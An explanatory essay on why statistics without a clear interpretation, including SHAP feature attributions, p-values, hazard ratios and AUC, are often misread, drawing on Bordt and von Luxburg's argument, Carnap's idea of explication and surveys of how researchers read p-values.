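# Why statistics without a defined interpretation are misread in practice

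## What is the argument, and what counts as a statistic?

A statistic is a rule that turns something complex, such as a table of medical records, into one number or a short list of numbers. Averages, p-values and error rates are all statistics. They save people from taking in the whole table, but they are easy to misread, and even trained scientists do so. Sebastian Bordt and Ulrike von Luxburg (2024), in *Statistics without Interpretation*, argued that the same problem will affect the newer scores that software produces to explain the predictions of machine-learning models. In their view, many of these scores lack an interpretation, which roughly means a clear link between the number and an ordinary question people want answered.

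*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case built on a public dataset of heart patients. A doctor uses a machine-learning model to predict whether a 43-year-old patient has chronic heart disease. Next to the prediction, the software shows a score for each item in the patient's record, and the score for age is −0.22. What can the doctor conclude from this number?

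A reader can learn very little from the −0.22 alone. It is a SHAP value. The SHAP method splits a model's prediction for one patient into a share for each input, by averaging what the input contributes over all the orders in which the inputs could be revealed. Adding the shares to the model's average prediction gives the prediction for this patient. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model's average score is 0.10 and the patient's other inputs together contribute 0.50. The patient's score is then 0.10 + 0.50 − 0.22 = 0.38. These are raw scores, not probabilities, so −0.22 does not mean 22 percentage points less risk. The model in the example classifies every patient with a score above zero as sick, so it can predict heart disease even when the value for age is negative.

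A busy doctor may naturally draw conclusions from the number that do not follow from the definition of a SHAP value. Günther and colleagues describe some of these. One is that similar patients of about the same age have similar SHAP values. If the doctor then sees a plot of many patients' values in which a 53-year-old has a value of zero, they might infer that their own patient's predicted risk would be higher in ten years, or that the model's predicted risk generally rises with age. Each conclusion requires the model to have some further property, and the doctor cannot tell from the −0.22 whether the model has it. The number also describes the model and not the disease, so it is not a finding about age and heart disease. A conclusion that does not follow from a statistic's definition and assumptions is an invalid reading.

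### Datasets, distributions and models

The doctor's example contains the main objects that a statistic can summarise. A dataset is a table. In the heart data, each row is a patient and each column is a feature, such as age, sex, resting blood pressure, cholesterol or maximum heart rate. A table with m rows and d columns holds m × d numbers.

A probability distribution describes the source of such rows. It assigns a probability to every record that could turn up, including records of patients who never came to any of the hospitals. Nobody observes the distribution directly, so researchers treat the dataset as a sample and try to infer the distribution from it.

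The trained model is a function, a fixed rule that takes an input and returns an output. Training chooses the rule, but someone who wants to explain a finished model can ignore how it was chosen. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) takes as given a function f that accepts d numbers and returns a score, whose sign determines a yes-or-no label. Such a function can be very long when written out in full. The model behind the doctor's plot of SHAP values combines 100 decision trees, each up to three yes-or-no questions deep. A tree of that depth can contain seven questions, so the model can contain 700, and nobody can predict its behaviour by reading through them.

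The most common kind of explanation algorithm takes a trained model and one input, such as one patient, and returns a description of how the model behaves for that input. If the description is a score for each feature, as with SHAP, researchers call it a feature attribution. Some other algorithms return a counterfactual explanation, which is a nearby input for which the model would have given a different output. For example, a bank's software might tell a rejected loan applicant with $4,000 in the account that a balance of $14,000 would have led to approval.

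### Three definitions of a statistic

*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2025), a revised version of the 2024 paper, gives a separate definition of a statistic for each kind of object. The definitions differ only in their input, and the output is always a list of k numbers, where k is usually small and often one.

**A statistic of a probability distribution** is a functional F: 𝒫(ℝᵈ) → ℝᵏ. A functional is a rule that takes an input such as a function or a distribution, and 𝒫(ℝᵈ) is the set of all probability distributions over records of d numbers. The mean is the standard example. If 50% of a population is 40 years old, 30% is 50 and 20% is 60, the mean age is 0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 60 = 47. Nobody in that population is 47, so a careless reader can misread even the mean.

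**A statistic of a dataset** is a function F: ℝᵈˣᵐ → ℝᵏ, which takes the m × d numbers in a table and returns k numbers. The p-value is one example. To compute it, a researcher assumes a null hypothesis for the sake of calculation, usually the claim that there is no effect. The p-value is the probability of a test result at least as extreme as the one observed, if the null hypothesis and the other assumptions of the model hold. The American Statistical Association gave much the same definition, informally, in its 2016 statement on p-values.

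RealKM's *Statisticians respond to misuse and misinterpretation of “statistical significance” (p-values) in research* gives a small example. Researchers match ten patients into five pairs and give one patient in each pair a new treatment and the other the current one. Under the null hypothesis, each treatment has an even chance of producing the better outcome in any pair. If the new treatment wins in all five pairs, the p-value is (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 0.03. If it wins in only four, the calculation must also include the more extreme result of five wins. There are five ways to win exactly four pairs and one way to win all five, so the p-value is 6/32, or about 0.19. The null hypothesis is part of the rule for calculating the p-value, so the same results would yield a different p-value under a different null hypothesis.

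**A statistic of a function** is a functional F: 𝓕(ℝᵈ) × 𝒫(ℝᵈ) × ℝᵈ → ℝᵏ. It takes a function (𝓕(ℝᵈ) is the set of all functions that turn d numbers into one), and it may also use a probability distribution and a single data point. The error rate of a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, is a simple case. If a model gives the wrong label to 12 in every 100 patients drawn from some population, its error rate on that population is 0.12. The calculation uses the model and the population and has no need of any particular patient. (Strictly, it also needs the true label for each patient. The 2024 version of the definition made room for one by using distributions over d + 1 numbers.)

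SHAP values depend on all three inputs, namely the model, the reference population and the patient. A toy model might add 0.02 to the score for every year of age, with no interaction between age and other variables. Its SHAP value for age is 0.02 times the difference between the patient's age and the average age in the reference population. If that average is 54, a 43-year-old gets 0.02 × (43 − 54) = −0.22. If the average is 40, the same patient gets +0.06 from the same model. A screen that shows the doctor only "age: −0.22" omits the reference population.

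These definitions are deliberately very broad. For Bordt and colleagues, statistics of functions include a model's derivative at a point, the nearest input that receives a different label, and measures of the model's fairness. A pointless rule would also qualify, such as one that returns the third decimal place of the model's score for a patient of average age. Whether something is a statistic depends only on its mathematical form, so its usefulness has to be established separately. Bordt and von Luxburg had already noted that there are infinitely many statistics of functions and that most will have no useful interpretation.

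The usage is also broader than in most statistics textbooks, where a statistic is a quantity computed from a sample and the mean of a whole population is a parameter. Bordt and von Luxburg acknowledge that they are extending the word's established meaning.

### The argument

An intuitive concept is an idea or question that people have before any mathematics, such as "which inputs mattered?" or "should I trust this prediction?". According to Bordt and colleagues, a statistic has an interpretation if it makes an intuitive concept precise and the relationship between the two is clear.

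1. Explanation algorithms are statistics: they reduce a complex object, the trained model, to a few numbers, much as the mean and the p-value reduce a distribution or a dataset.
2. People often misread simple statistics, even ones that have an interpretation.
3. Many explanation algorithms are more complex than those statistics and have no interpretation.
4. People are at least as likely to misread a statistic that is more complex and has no interpretation.
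5. Therefore people will often misread the outputs of many explanation algorithms too.

The main example supporting the second premise is the p-value, which readers mistake for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Another is the 95% confidence interval, a range produced by a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Bordt and colleagues think errors are especially common when the reader is a scientist from another discipline or a decision-maker who is not a scientist. Many people who receive explanations of a model's output belong to one of these groups.

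The third premise is about many, but not all, explanation algorithms. Counterfactual explanations are an exception on their account, because it is clear which question they address, namely what would have to change for the model to give a different prediction. Their main example of a family without an interpretation is feature attribution, which includes the doctor's −0.22.

The fourth premise is implicit in the remark that, since people misread even simple statistics, errors with complex ones are "not surprising". It does not appear as a separate step in either version of the paper, but the conclusion does not follow without it. Somebody could accept that p-values are often misread and that SHAP values have no interpretation, and still think that users are more cautious with an unfamiliar score than with a familiar one.

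It takes surveys and experiments to find out how often people misread simple statistics and whether complexity and the lack of an interpretation make the problem worse. Supporting the claim that many explanation algorithms have no interpretation instead requires comparing what each method computes with what its users want to know.

### From the 2024 preprint to the 2025 position paper

Bordt and von Luxburg posted *Statistics without Interpretation* as a preprint on 5 February 2024. Its public record lists four revisions between 31 January and 16 June 2025, the last marked as the final copy for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). By then Raidl had joined as an author and the title had changed. The paper appeared in the July 2025 conference proceedings as a position paper. Position papers argue for a view about a field and do not have to report new experiments.

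The emphasis also changed. The preprint centers on the prediction that such statistics will be misread. Its abstract states that complex statistical methods without a clear interpretation "are bound to lead to errors in interpretation", and the text claims that invalid readings accompany such methods "almost all the time". The 2025 text keeps a section on misreading, whose heading still says that statistics without interpretation lead to errors, but it drops the words "bound to" and makes the prediction one part of a broader argument.

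That larger case is that explainable machine learning, the field that produces explanation algorithms, is applied statistics for functions. Bordt and colleagues call the field "statistics by another name" in their lay summary. They contrast this with the view that an algorithm's explanation should resemble the account a person gives of their own behaviour. One lesson they draw is that someone who wants to know whether a model is fair should compute a measure of fairness directly rather than infer the answer from feature attributions.

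A reader can accept either of the two claims without the other. It is close to a matter of definition that explanation algorithms are statistics of functions, but a reader who accepts this can still doubt that their users are bound to go wrong. Someone who finds the comparison with statistics strained may still expect doctors to misread a value of −0.22 reported without an interpretation.

The revision also dropped some of the preprint's material, including a fourth definition, for statistics of a learning algorithm (the training procedure, as opposed to the model it produces). It also gave a more precise meaning to "interpretation", the term on which the argument depends most. In 2024 Bordt and von Luxburg called it a "fluffy term" and declined to define it precisely, relying instead on examples of questions people ask about models. The 2025 text introduced the formal definition, which requires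 a clear relationship to an intuitive concept.

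## When does a statistic have an interpretation?

Under the 2025 definition, a statistic has an interpretation if it makes an intuitive concept precise in a clear way. A classifier's error rate easily meets this definition. It makes precise the idea of how often the model is wrong, and a low error rate means that the model will probably label the next patient from the same population correctly. A statistic has no interpretation if it corresponds to no intuitive concept, or if nobody can say exactly how its formula relates to the concept. Bordt and colleagues find the second fault with feature attributions.

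### Replacing a vague idea with an exact one

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of step explication. He defined it in 1950 as "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He called the inexact concept the explicandum and its exact replacement the explicatum. For example, "warm" is an inexact concept and "has a temperature of 25 degrees" is an exact one.

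Replacing an inexact idea with an exact one starts with examples that settle which use of a word is meant, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*. The replacement should then be exact, similar enough to the original idea to serve the same purpose, fruitful for further research, and as simple as those aims allow. The match need not be perfect. For example, people once counted whales as fish in everyday speech, but biologists found it more useful to exclude them.

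Carnap's work on confirmation shows that defining an idea precisely can reveal two meanings. Scientists who say that evidence confirms a hypothesis may mean that it makes the hypothesis likely, or only that it makes it more likely than before. Suppose that 1% of people have a disease, and that 10% of those who test positive have it. A positive test raises the probability of disease from 1% to 10%, which makes the disease more likely but still unlikely. Carnap later admitted that he had confused the two meanings in parts of his own book on the subject.

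No proof can show that an explication has succeeded, because a proof needs exact statements and the original idea is not exact. Carnap's criteria are also matters of degree, so there is no single correct replacement. The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject and leaves the original problem unsolved. Carnap replied that vague wording often caused the problem. Strawson's worry matters in practice for statistics, because a user who asks a broad question and gets the answer to a narrower one may not notice the switch.

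### Convergence and derivation

Bordt and colleagues accept that strict proof is impossible, but describe two kinds of argument that come close to it.

The convergence argument applies when people have tried to make the same idea precise in different ways. If mathematicians can prove that the resulting definitions are equivalent, this suggests that they describe something real. The standard example is computability. In the 1930s, logicians wanted to say exactly which functions of whole numbers a person could calculate by following fixed rules, without ingenuity. Alan Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Alonzo Church used expressions that are rewritten step by step through substitution, and Kurt Gödel used systems of equations. The three definitions look very different, but they cover exactly the same functions.

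The three definitions have been proved equivalent, but this doesn't prove that they match the informal idea, because all three could leave out the same thing. A counterexample would be a function that a person can clearly calculate by rule but that no Turing machine can compute. Nobody has found one, which is good evidence, though not proof, that the definitions match the informal idea.

An argument by derivation starts from conditions that any acceptable formalisation should meet, and then shows that only one formalism meets them. Bordt and colleagues give the example of a theorem that the physicist Richard Cox published in 1946, about how strongly a person should believe a claim given some evidence. In outline, its conditions are as follows:

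1. A single number represents each degree of belief.
2. The degree of belief that a claim is false depends only on the degree of belief that it is true.
3. The degree of belief in "A and B" depends only on the degree of belief in A and the degree of belief in B if A is true.
4. Two valid ways of working out the same degree of belief give the same number.

With some technical assumptions, it follows that degrees of belief must obey the rules of probability, apart from a possible change of scale. If someone's degree of belief in rain tomorrow is 0.5, and their degree of belief in wind if it rains is 0.4, then their degree of belief in both must be 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

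The theorem does not prove that its conditions are right, and someone might reject the first one. A person who has seen 500 heads in a thousand tosses of a coin will give heads a probability of 0.5, and so may a person who knows nothing about the coin. It is not obvious that one number describes both states of mind. Deriving the formula from conditions therefore moves the disagreement from the formula to the conditions, where it may be easier to settle.

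### Simple definitions and experiments

In the 2024 version, Bordt and von Luxburg took a more practical approach and wrote that the meaning of some statistics follows directly from a simple definition, as with counterfactual explanations and measures of fairness. But a simple definition is not always enough. The gradient of an image classifier is defined as how fast the output changes as each pixel changes, but one cannot tell from this definition which practical questions about the classifier the gradient can answer.

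The alternative is to find out by experiment what a statistic is useful for. Bordt and von Luxburg compare this to studying a biomarker, a measurable sign of what is happening in a body. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients with a high level of some protein relapse within a year, compared with 10 of 100 with a low level. If the result holds up in further studies, doctors can use the protein to judge the risk of relapse without knowing what it does. But they have learned this only for patients like those in the studies, so Bordt and von Luxburg ask for rigorous research, not just a few encouraging examples, to specify the conditions under which a statistic is useful.

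The biomarker fits the 2025 definition poorly because a protein level predicts relapse but does not formalise the concept of relapse. The 2025 paper also does not include experiments among its arguments for an interpretation, so a statistic whose meaning comes only from testing may qualify under the 2024 account but not the 2025 one.

Bordt and von Luxburg also propose a default rule that researchers should assume a statistic has no interpretation until someone demonstrates one. If two researchers disagree, the one who believes in the interpretation should state it or name the questions that people can answer with the statistic. They propose this partly because they know of no valid method for showing that a statistic has no interpretation. The rule is sensible, but it weakens the claim that many explanation algorithms lack an interpretation, which then means only that nobody has shown one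 yet.

They also doubt that mathematical properties alone, such as the axioms behind SHAP values, can give a statistic a meaning. This is consistent with the later paper's support for arguments by derivation if a derivation counts only when the intuitive concept clearly requires its conditions.

### The mean and the median

Suppose five households earn $20,000, $25,000, $30,000, $35,000 and $540,000 a year. Their total income is $650,000, so the mean is $130,000. The median, the income of the household in the middle, is $30,000.

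The mean and the median both have a simple definition. The mean is what each household would have if they shared the total equally. It can also be derived, as the only number that gives the total when multiplied by the number of households. A government planning a 10% tax can multiply $130,000 by five, take 10%, and correctly expect $65,000. If it used the median, it would expect $15,000. The median is better for judging whether a household on $32,000 is in the upper half.

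The question "What does a typical household earn?" is harder to answer, because the mean and the median are both reasonable ways to define "typical" and they differ by $100,000. Most people would probably choose the median here, since four of the five households earn far less than the mean. But that choice depends on a judgment about what "typical" should mean, which calculation can't settle. Whether the mean has a clear interpretation therefore depends on the question.

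### The hazard ratio

Medical trials often measure how long patients go without some event, such as a heart attack or death. The hazard at a given time is the rate at which the event occurs among patients who have not yet had it. The hazard ratio is the hazard in the treated group divided by the hazard in the control group. Researchers usually estimate it with David Cox's proportional hazards model, which assumes that the ratio stays constant over time. The hazard ratio is among the most common measures of treatment effects, and Martinussen, Vansteelandt and Andersen (2018), in *Subtleties in the interpretation of hazard ratios*, call it "the source of much misinterpretation".

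The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán started much of the current debate with a 2010 commentary, *The Hazards of Hazard Ratios*. *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies* (Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2025) recounts his main example, a trial of hormone therapy in which the hazard ratio for heart disease fell from 1.81 in the first year to about 0.70 after six years. Hernán pointed out that a treatment could be harmful throughout and still produce this pattern, which makes it look as if the treatment had begun to protect women. If the treatment causes the most susceptible women to fall ill early, those still healthy in the treated group will be less susceptible on average than those still healthy in the control group.

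Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026), in *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation*, show the mechanism with an invented trial of a beneficial treatment. Half of the patients carry an undiscovered genetic risk factor, and the treatment halves the hazard of death for carriers and non-carriers alike. With time in years, the numbers are:

| | Control | New treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard for carriers | 0.50 | 0.25 |
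| Hazard for non-carriers | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Survivors after five years, out of 500 | 173 | 267 |
| Carriers among the survivors | 21 (12%) | 72 (27%) |
| Average hazard among the survivors | 0.149 | 0.104 |

At the start, the average hazards are 0.30 and 0.15, so the hazard ratio is 0.5. After five years it is 0.104/0.149, or about 0.7. The treatment still halves every patient's hazard. The ratio has risen, making the treatment look weaker, because the treatment kept more carriers alive. The 0.7 is therefore not the factor by which the treatment changes an individual's hazard, although Bartlett and colleagues note that some textbooks interpret hazard ratios this way.

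They defend a different reading, in which the death rate among those still alive at five years would be about 0.7 times as high if the whole population received the new treatment as it would be if the whole population received the control. This is a causal statement about the population, even though the two sets of survivors differ. An earlier preprint, *How to interpret hazard ratios* (Bartlett, Magirr and Morris, 2026), supports the point with a definition from Hernán's own textbook with James Robins. Under that definition, a population causal effect is any comparison of a quantity computed from the distribution of outcomes under each treatment. A constant hazard ratio qualifies because it equals the logarithm of the survival probability with treatment divided by the logarithm of the survival probability without it. If 80% would survive with treatment and 64% without, the ratio is log 0.80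 / log 0.64 = 0.5.

*On Defense of the Hazard Ratio* (Ying and Xu, 2023) shows that whether a hazard ratio has a causal interpretation depends on the definition of a causal effect. Hernán and Robins explicitly include hazards in their definition. Donald Rubin's definition requires a comparison of the same people under both treatments. A hazard ratio that changes over time does not, in its usual form, meet this requirement, because different people would survive under each treatment. Some statisticians have proposed comparing only people who would survive whichever treatment they received. Ying and Xu object that no trial can identify these people, because each patient receives only one treatment.

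Researchers also disagree about how much the problem matters in practice. Abrahamowicz and colleagues simulated trials with a hidden risk factor and found that the distortion was modest unless the factor was very strong. In one scenario, where half of the patients had a factor that multiplied the hazard by five, a true hazard ratio of 2 appeared, on average, as roughly 1.8. They also concluded that hidden susceptibility was very unlikely to explain most of the change in the hormone trial. These results concern the size of the error and don't settle how to interpret the hazard ratio.

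For patients, that question is usually about their chances over some period. In *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, Dumas and Stensrud (2025) warn that people often mistake the hazard ratio for a ratio of risks. Suppose the yearly hazard is 5% without treatment and 2.5% with it. The hazard ratio is 0.5, but the ratio of risks is 0.53 over five years and 0.62 over twenty. Dumas and Stensrud prefer to report the difference in survival at a stated time, which is closer to what patients ask. Bartlett and colleagues defend the hazard ratio but agree that such measures may be preferable.

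### The area under the ROC curve

The second dispute is about the area under the ROC curve (AUC), a measure of how well a classifier performs. Many classifiers give each patient a score, and someone chooses a threshold above which a patient counts as sick. Lowering the threshold catches more sick patients but causes more false alarms. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots this trade-off for every possible threshold. The AUC is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for one that scores patients at random.

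The AUC can be interpreted as the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. For example, if three sick patients score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two healthy ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the sick patient scores higher in five of the six possible sick-healthy pairs. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

*Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) accepted this reading but objected to using the AUC to measure the harm from a classifier's mistakes. Missing a sick patient and raising a false alarm usually do different amounts of harm, and the ratio between them is often unknown. A researcher could find the best threshold for each possible ratio and then average the resulting harm, giving more weight to the ratios that seem more plausible. Hand proved that the AUC is equivalent to an average of this kind, except that the weights depend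 on the scores of the classifier under evaluation. Someone who compares two models by AUC may therefore treat a missed diagnosis as relatively worse for one model than for the other. Hand called this "nonsensical", because the relative harm depends on the disease and not on the model, and proposed an alternative that uses the same weights for every classifier.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, traced the model-dependent weights to Hand's assumption that users always choose the best threshold. They assumed instead that the user takes the score of a randomly picked patient as the threshold, and that every balance between the two kinds of error is equally likely. The expected loss is then (1 − AUC)/2 + 1/4 for any classifier, so the weights no longer depend on the model. An AUC of 0.83 gives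 an expected loss of 0.335. Even a perfect classifier has an expected loss of 0.25, because a randomly chosen threshold is often not the best one.

Setting the threshold by picking a patient at random makes the AUC coherent as a measure of loss, but few hospitals would do this. Flach and colleagues answer that the best threshold is often unavailable too, because the one that works best on old data may not be the best on new data. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) later linked several performance measures to expected loss in the same way, and advised users to start from what they know about the conditions in which they will use the model.

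The AUC, the area under the ROC curve, equals both the probability of ranking a random sick patient above a random healthy one and the average share of sick patients caught when every false-alarm rate is equally likely. The agreement between these interpretations makes the AUC a convincing measure of ranking, but it doesn't show that the AUC accounts for how harmful different mistakes are.

### Clear to whom?

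Bordt and colleagues do not say to whom the relationship between statistic and concept must be clear. They write that people can interpret counterfactual explanations without specialised knowledge, which suggests they mean ordinary users. But they also hold that the p-value has an interpretation, although trained scientists often misread it. That is consistent only if "clear" means clear to someone who knows the definition and can work out what follows from it.

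The argument needs "clear" to mean clear to experts. If it meant clear to users, a statistic that most users misread would lack an interpretation by definition, so p-values could not be an example of a statistic that people misread even though it has an interpretation. But under the expert standard, having an interpretation does little to protect users from misreading a statistic.

Experts also sometimes disagree. In both disputes, they mostly accept each other's mathematics but differ over which question the statistic should be used to answer. Much of the disagreement goes away once somebody states the question, so it seems better to say that a statistic has an interpretation for a particular question than that it has one in general.

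But this could make the definition too easy to satisfy. The third decimal place of a model's score is a clear answer to the question "what is the third decimal place?". Bordt and colleagues can exclude such cases by requiring a concept that people had before the mathematics. Applied strictly, however, this requirement might also exclude the defence of the hazard ratio, since few people wonder about death rates in two differently composed groups of survivors until they have studied statistics. Carnap's criterion of fruitfulness is more helpful here, because it excludes the third decimal place, which is no use in making decisions, but keeps the AUC, which can help a hospital choose a model for deciding which patients to examine first.

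Carnap's criteria can also be met to different degrees, whereas the 2025 definition allows only yes or no. Degrees suit the hazard ratio better. When events are rare, it is close to the ratio of risks, so the common mistake of reading it as that ratio does little harm. Dumas and Stensrud calculated when the two would differ by no more than 2%. A five-year risk of 10% was low enough in one of their invented trials but not in the other, so a fixed cutoff for "rare" would not settle whether the two ratios are close enough. If interpretation is a matter of degree, critics of an explanation algorithm have to show how far its output is from answering the user's question, and how much that gap affects the user's decision.

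## What does a p-value say, and how do trained people read it?

Most misreadings of the p-value differ from its definition by only a few words, so the exact wording matters.

Besides the null hypothesis, the calculation rests on other assumptions about how the data came about, such as that the researchers assigned patients to treatments at random and that nobody left out results they disliked. Together these assumptions form the model. The researcher chooses a test statistic T, which measures how far the data lie from what the model predicts, and calculates its value t for the data at hand. In symbols, the p-value is

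p = P(T ≥ t, if every assumption of the model is true, including the null hypothesis).

Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times and gets 60 heads. The null hypothesis is that the coin is fair, and T is the distance between the number of heads and 50, so t = 10. With a fair coin, the number of heads is at least 10 away from 50 in 5.7% of such series, so the p-value is 0.057. With 61 heads it would have been 0.035. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is 0.05 or less, so one more head would have made this result significant.

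The p-value measures how unusual data like these would be if the coin were fair and nothing else had gone wrong. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress that it measures how compatible the data are with the entire model, from 0 for complete incompatibility to 1 for a perfect fit. A p-value may therefore be small because the null hypothesis is false or because some other assumption is. If a company tests 20 useless drugs and publishes only the smallest p-value, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that this p-value will be 0.05 or less. The null hypothesis is true for the published drug, but the model also assumes that nobody picked the result for its small p-value, and that assumption is false.

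When every assumption holds, p-values fall about evenly between 0 and 1, so about 5% of them are 0.05 or less. A researcher who uses 0.05 as the threshold will therefore get a false alarm in about 5% of the tests in which there is nothing to find, and it is easy to forget that the 5% refers only to those tests.

### From the data to the hypothesis

Most people who run a test want to know how likely the null hypothesis is to be true given the data. The p-value is instead the probability of data given that hypothesis. Mistaking the p-value for the probability that the null hypothesis is true is called the inverse probability error. According to *Null hypothesis significance tests* (2014), the error is widespread even among statistics teachers and in textbooks, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has called it the "permanent illusion".

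A result can be very improbable under a hypothesis even when the hypothesis is probably true. In a fair lottery, for example, a particular player might have a one in ten million chance of winning. If that player wins, we wouldn't conclude from the win alone that the lottery was probably rigged.

In research the gap is smaller but can still be large. Suppose that scientists test 1,000 hypotheses, and that 100 of them describe real effects. The tests have a power of 80%, which means that a test has an 80% chance of giving a significant result if the effect is real. The threshold is 0.05. The results will then look like this, on average:

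| | Real effect | No effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not significant | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| All hypotheses | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 125 significant results, 45 are false, which is 36%. The threshold of 5% is correct too, but it is a share of a different group: 45 is 5% of the 900 hypotheses with no effect. Bayes' rule, the general formula for turning one kind of probability into the other, gives the same answer:

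P(no effect | significant) = (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.36.

The formula needs the share of real effects and the power, neither of which is part of the p-value. If 500 of the 1,000 hypotheses were real, only 25 of 425 significant results would be false, or 6%. Someone who took the 5% threshold for the risk that a significant result is false would then be nearly right, by luck. If only 10 hypotheses were real, 86% of the significant results would be false. Low power also raises this share. With 100 real effects and a power of 50%, it would be 47%. *The Null Ritual* (Gigerenzer, Krauss and Vitouch, 2004) reports that Jacob Cohen found an average power of about 50% for medium-sized effects in a major psychology journal in 1962, and that it was no better 24 years later.

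The 36% applies to all the significant results together, and the size of each p-value still matters. If all the real effects are equally large and the test statistic follows the usual bell curve, about 12 of the 1,000 p-values will fall between 0.04 and 0.05, and 9 of those 12 will be false alarms. About 32 will fall below 0.001, and only one of those will be a false alarm. So readers are right to trust smaller p-values more, as long as they don't treat the p-value itself as the probability of being wrong.

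Gigerenzer and colleagues consider HIV tests for people in no known risk group, about 1 in 10,000 of whom have the virus. The test almost always detects an infection, and it gives a false positive for 1 in 10,000 uninfected people. If the null hypothesis is that a person is not infected, a positive test has a p-value of 0.0001. But among 10,000 people there will be about one true positive and one false positive, so someone who tests positive has only about a 50% chance of being infected.

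### Evidence, decisions and a mixture of the two

The p-value grew out of work by the statistician Karl Pearson, and Ronald Fisher popularized it in a 1925 handbook for researchers. Fisher treated it as a measure of how strong a particular data set's evidence is against a null hypothesis. At first he recommended a conventional level, such as 0.05, for deciding which results deserved further attention. By the 1950s he opposed fixed levels and advised researchers to report the exact p-value and leave the judgment to their colleagues.

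In 1933, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, Karl's son, published a different theory, which was meant to provide a rule for acting rather than a measure of evidence. Before the experiment, the researcher states two competing hypotheses and decides how often the rule may wrongly reject each one. Alpha is the rate of rejecting the first hypothesis when it is true, and beta is the rate of rejecting the second when it is true. A factory that checks batches of screws might set both at 10%, after weighing the cost of scrapping good batches against the cost of shipping bad ones. P-values of 0.06 and 0.001 then lead to the same decision, and the error rate is 10% in either case, because it describes the rule rather than the individual batch. Fisher objected that this might suit industrial quality control, but that scientists do not repeatedly run the same experiment.

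Textbook writers in psychology and education then combined the two theories without telling readers there were two. Gigerenzer and colleagues call the result the "null ritual". The researcher sets up a null hypothesis of no difference, never says what the alternative predicts, rejects the null at 5%, accepts the research hypothesis, and does this every time. The mixture takes the p-value, calculated after the experiment, from Fisher and the language of error rates from Neyman and Pearson. Someone taught this mixture can easily report p = 0.01 as a 1% risk of being wrong, which neither theory allows. J. P. Guilford's widely read 1942 textbook told students that, depending on the result, the hypothesis was "probably correct" or "probably wrong".

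The American Statistical Association tried to correct misreadings of p-values in its 2016 statement, whose six principles McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025) reprint in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*. The first is that p-values can indicate how incompatible the data are with a specified model. The second is that they do not measure the probability that the hypothesis is true or that chance alone produced the data. Others are that conclusions should not be based only on whether a p-value passes a threshold, that reporting should be full, and that a p-value does not measure the size or importance of an effect.

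A p-value depends on the number of coin tosses as well as on how uneven the results are. In a test of whether a coin is fair, 60 heads in 100 tosses give a p-value of 0.057, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. Getting 5,100 heads in 10,000 tosses gives a p-value of 0.047, which is below the threshold even though only 51% of the tosses were heads.

According to the sixth principle, a p-value is not by itself a good measure of evidence regarding a model or hypothesis, though Fisher wanted it for roughly that purpose. The p-value has a clear interpretation as a measure of how unusual the data would be under the model, but statisticians have disagreed for a century about how much it can help in deciding what to believe.

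### Six false statements

In a 1986 book, Michael Oakes published the best-known survey of how researchers read p-values. He asked 70 academic psychologists in Britain to imagine an experiment with a treatment group and a control group of 20 people each, in which a standard test of the difference between the two averages gives t = 2.7 and p = 0.01. The psychologists then marked six statements about this result as true or false, and all six were false.

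Haller and Krauss (2002), in *Misinterpretations of Significance*, put the same statements to psychologists at German universities. Their sample, drawn from six universities, included 44 students who had passed at least one statistics course, 39 professors and lecturers who did not teach statistics, and 30 people who did, from professors to teaching assistants. They told everyone that several or none of the statements might be correct. Gigerenzer and colleagues give the percentages who marked each statement as true:

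| Statement (shortened) | British psychologists | German students | German lecturers, other subjects | German statistics teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The null hypothesis is absolutely disproved | 1 | 34 | 15 | 10 |
| 2. You have found the probability that the null hypothesis is true | 36 | 32 | 26 | 17 |
| 3. The experimental hypothesis is absolutely proved | 6 | 20 | 13 | 10 |
| 4. You can deduce the probability that the experimental hypothesis is true | 66 | 59 | 33 | 33 |
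| 5. If you reject the null hypothesis, you know the probability that this is the wrong decision | 86 | 68 | 67 | 73 |
| 6. If you repeated the experiment many times, 99% of the results would be significant | 60 | 41 | 49 | 37 |

Statements 1 and 3 are false because a test gives a probability, never a proof. Statements 2 and 4 assign a probability to a hypothesis. Statement 5 also does this, but indirectly. Rejecting the null hypothesis is wrong only if that hypothesis is true, so the probability of a wrong decision is the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

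Statement 6 equates a p-value of 1% with a 99% chance that a repeat of the experiment would give a significant result. The real chance depends on the size of the effect. If the true effect were exactly as large as the first experiment estimated, an identical experiment would give a significant result about three quarters of the time. If there were no effect, it would do so 5% of the time.

In Oakes's survey, 97% of respondents accepted at least one false statement. *Abandon Statistical Significance* (2017) reports that all 44 German students failed to reject at least one of the six false statements, as did 35 of the 39 lecturers in other subjects and 24 of the 30 statistics teachers. Writers on the subject most often quote the figure for statistics teachers, 80%.

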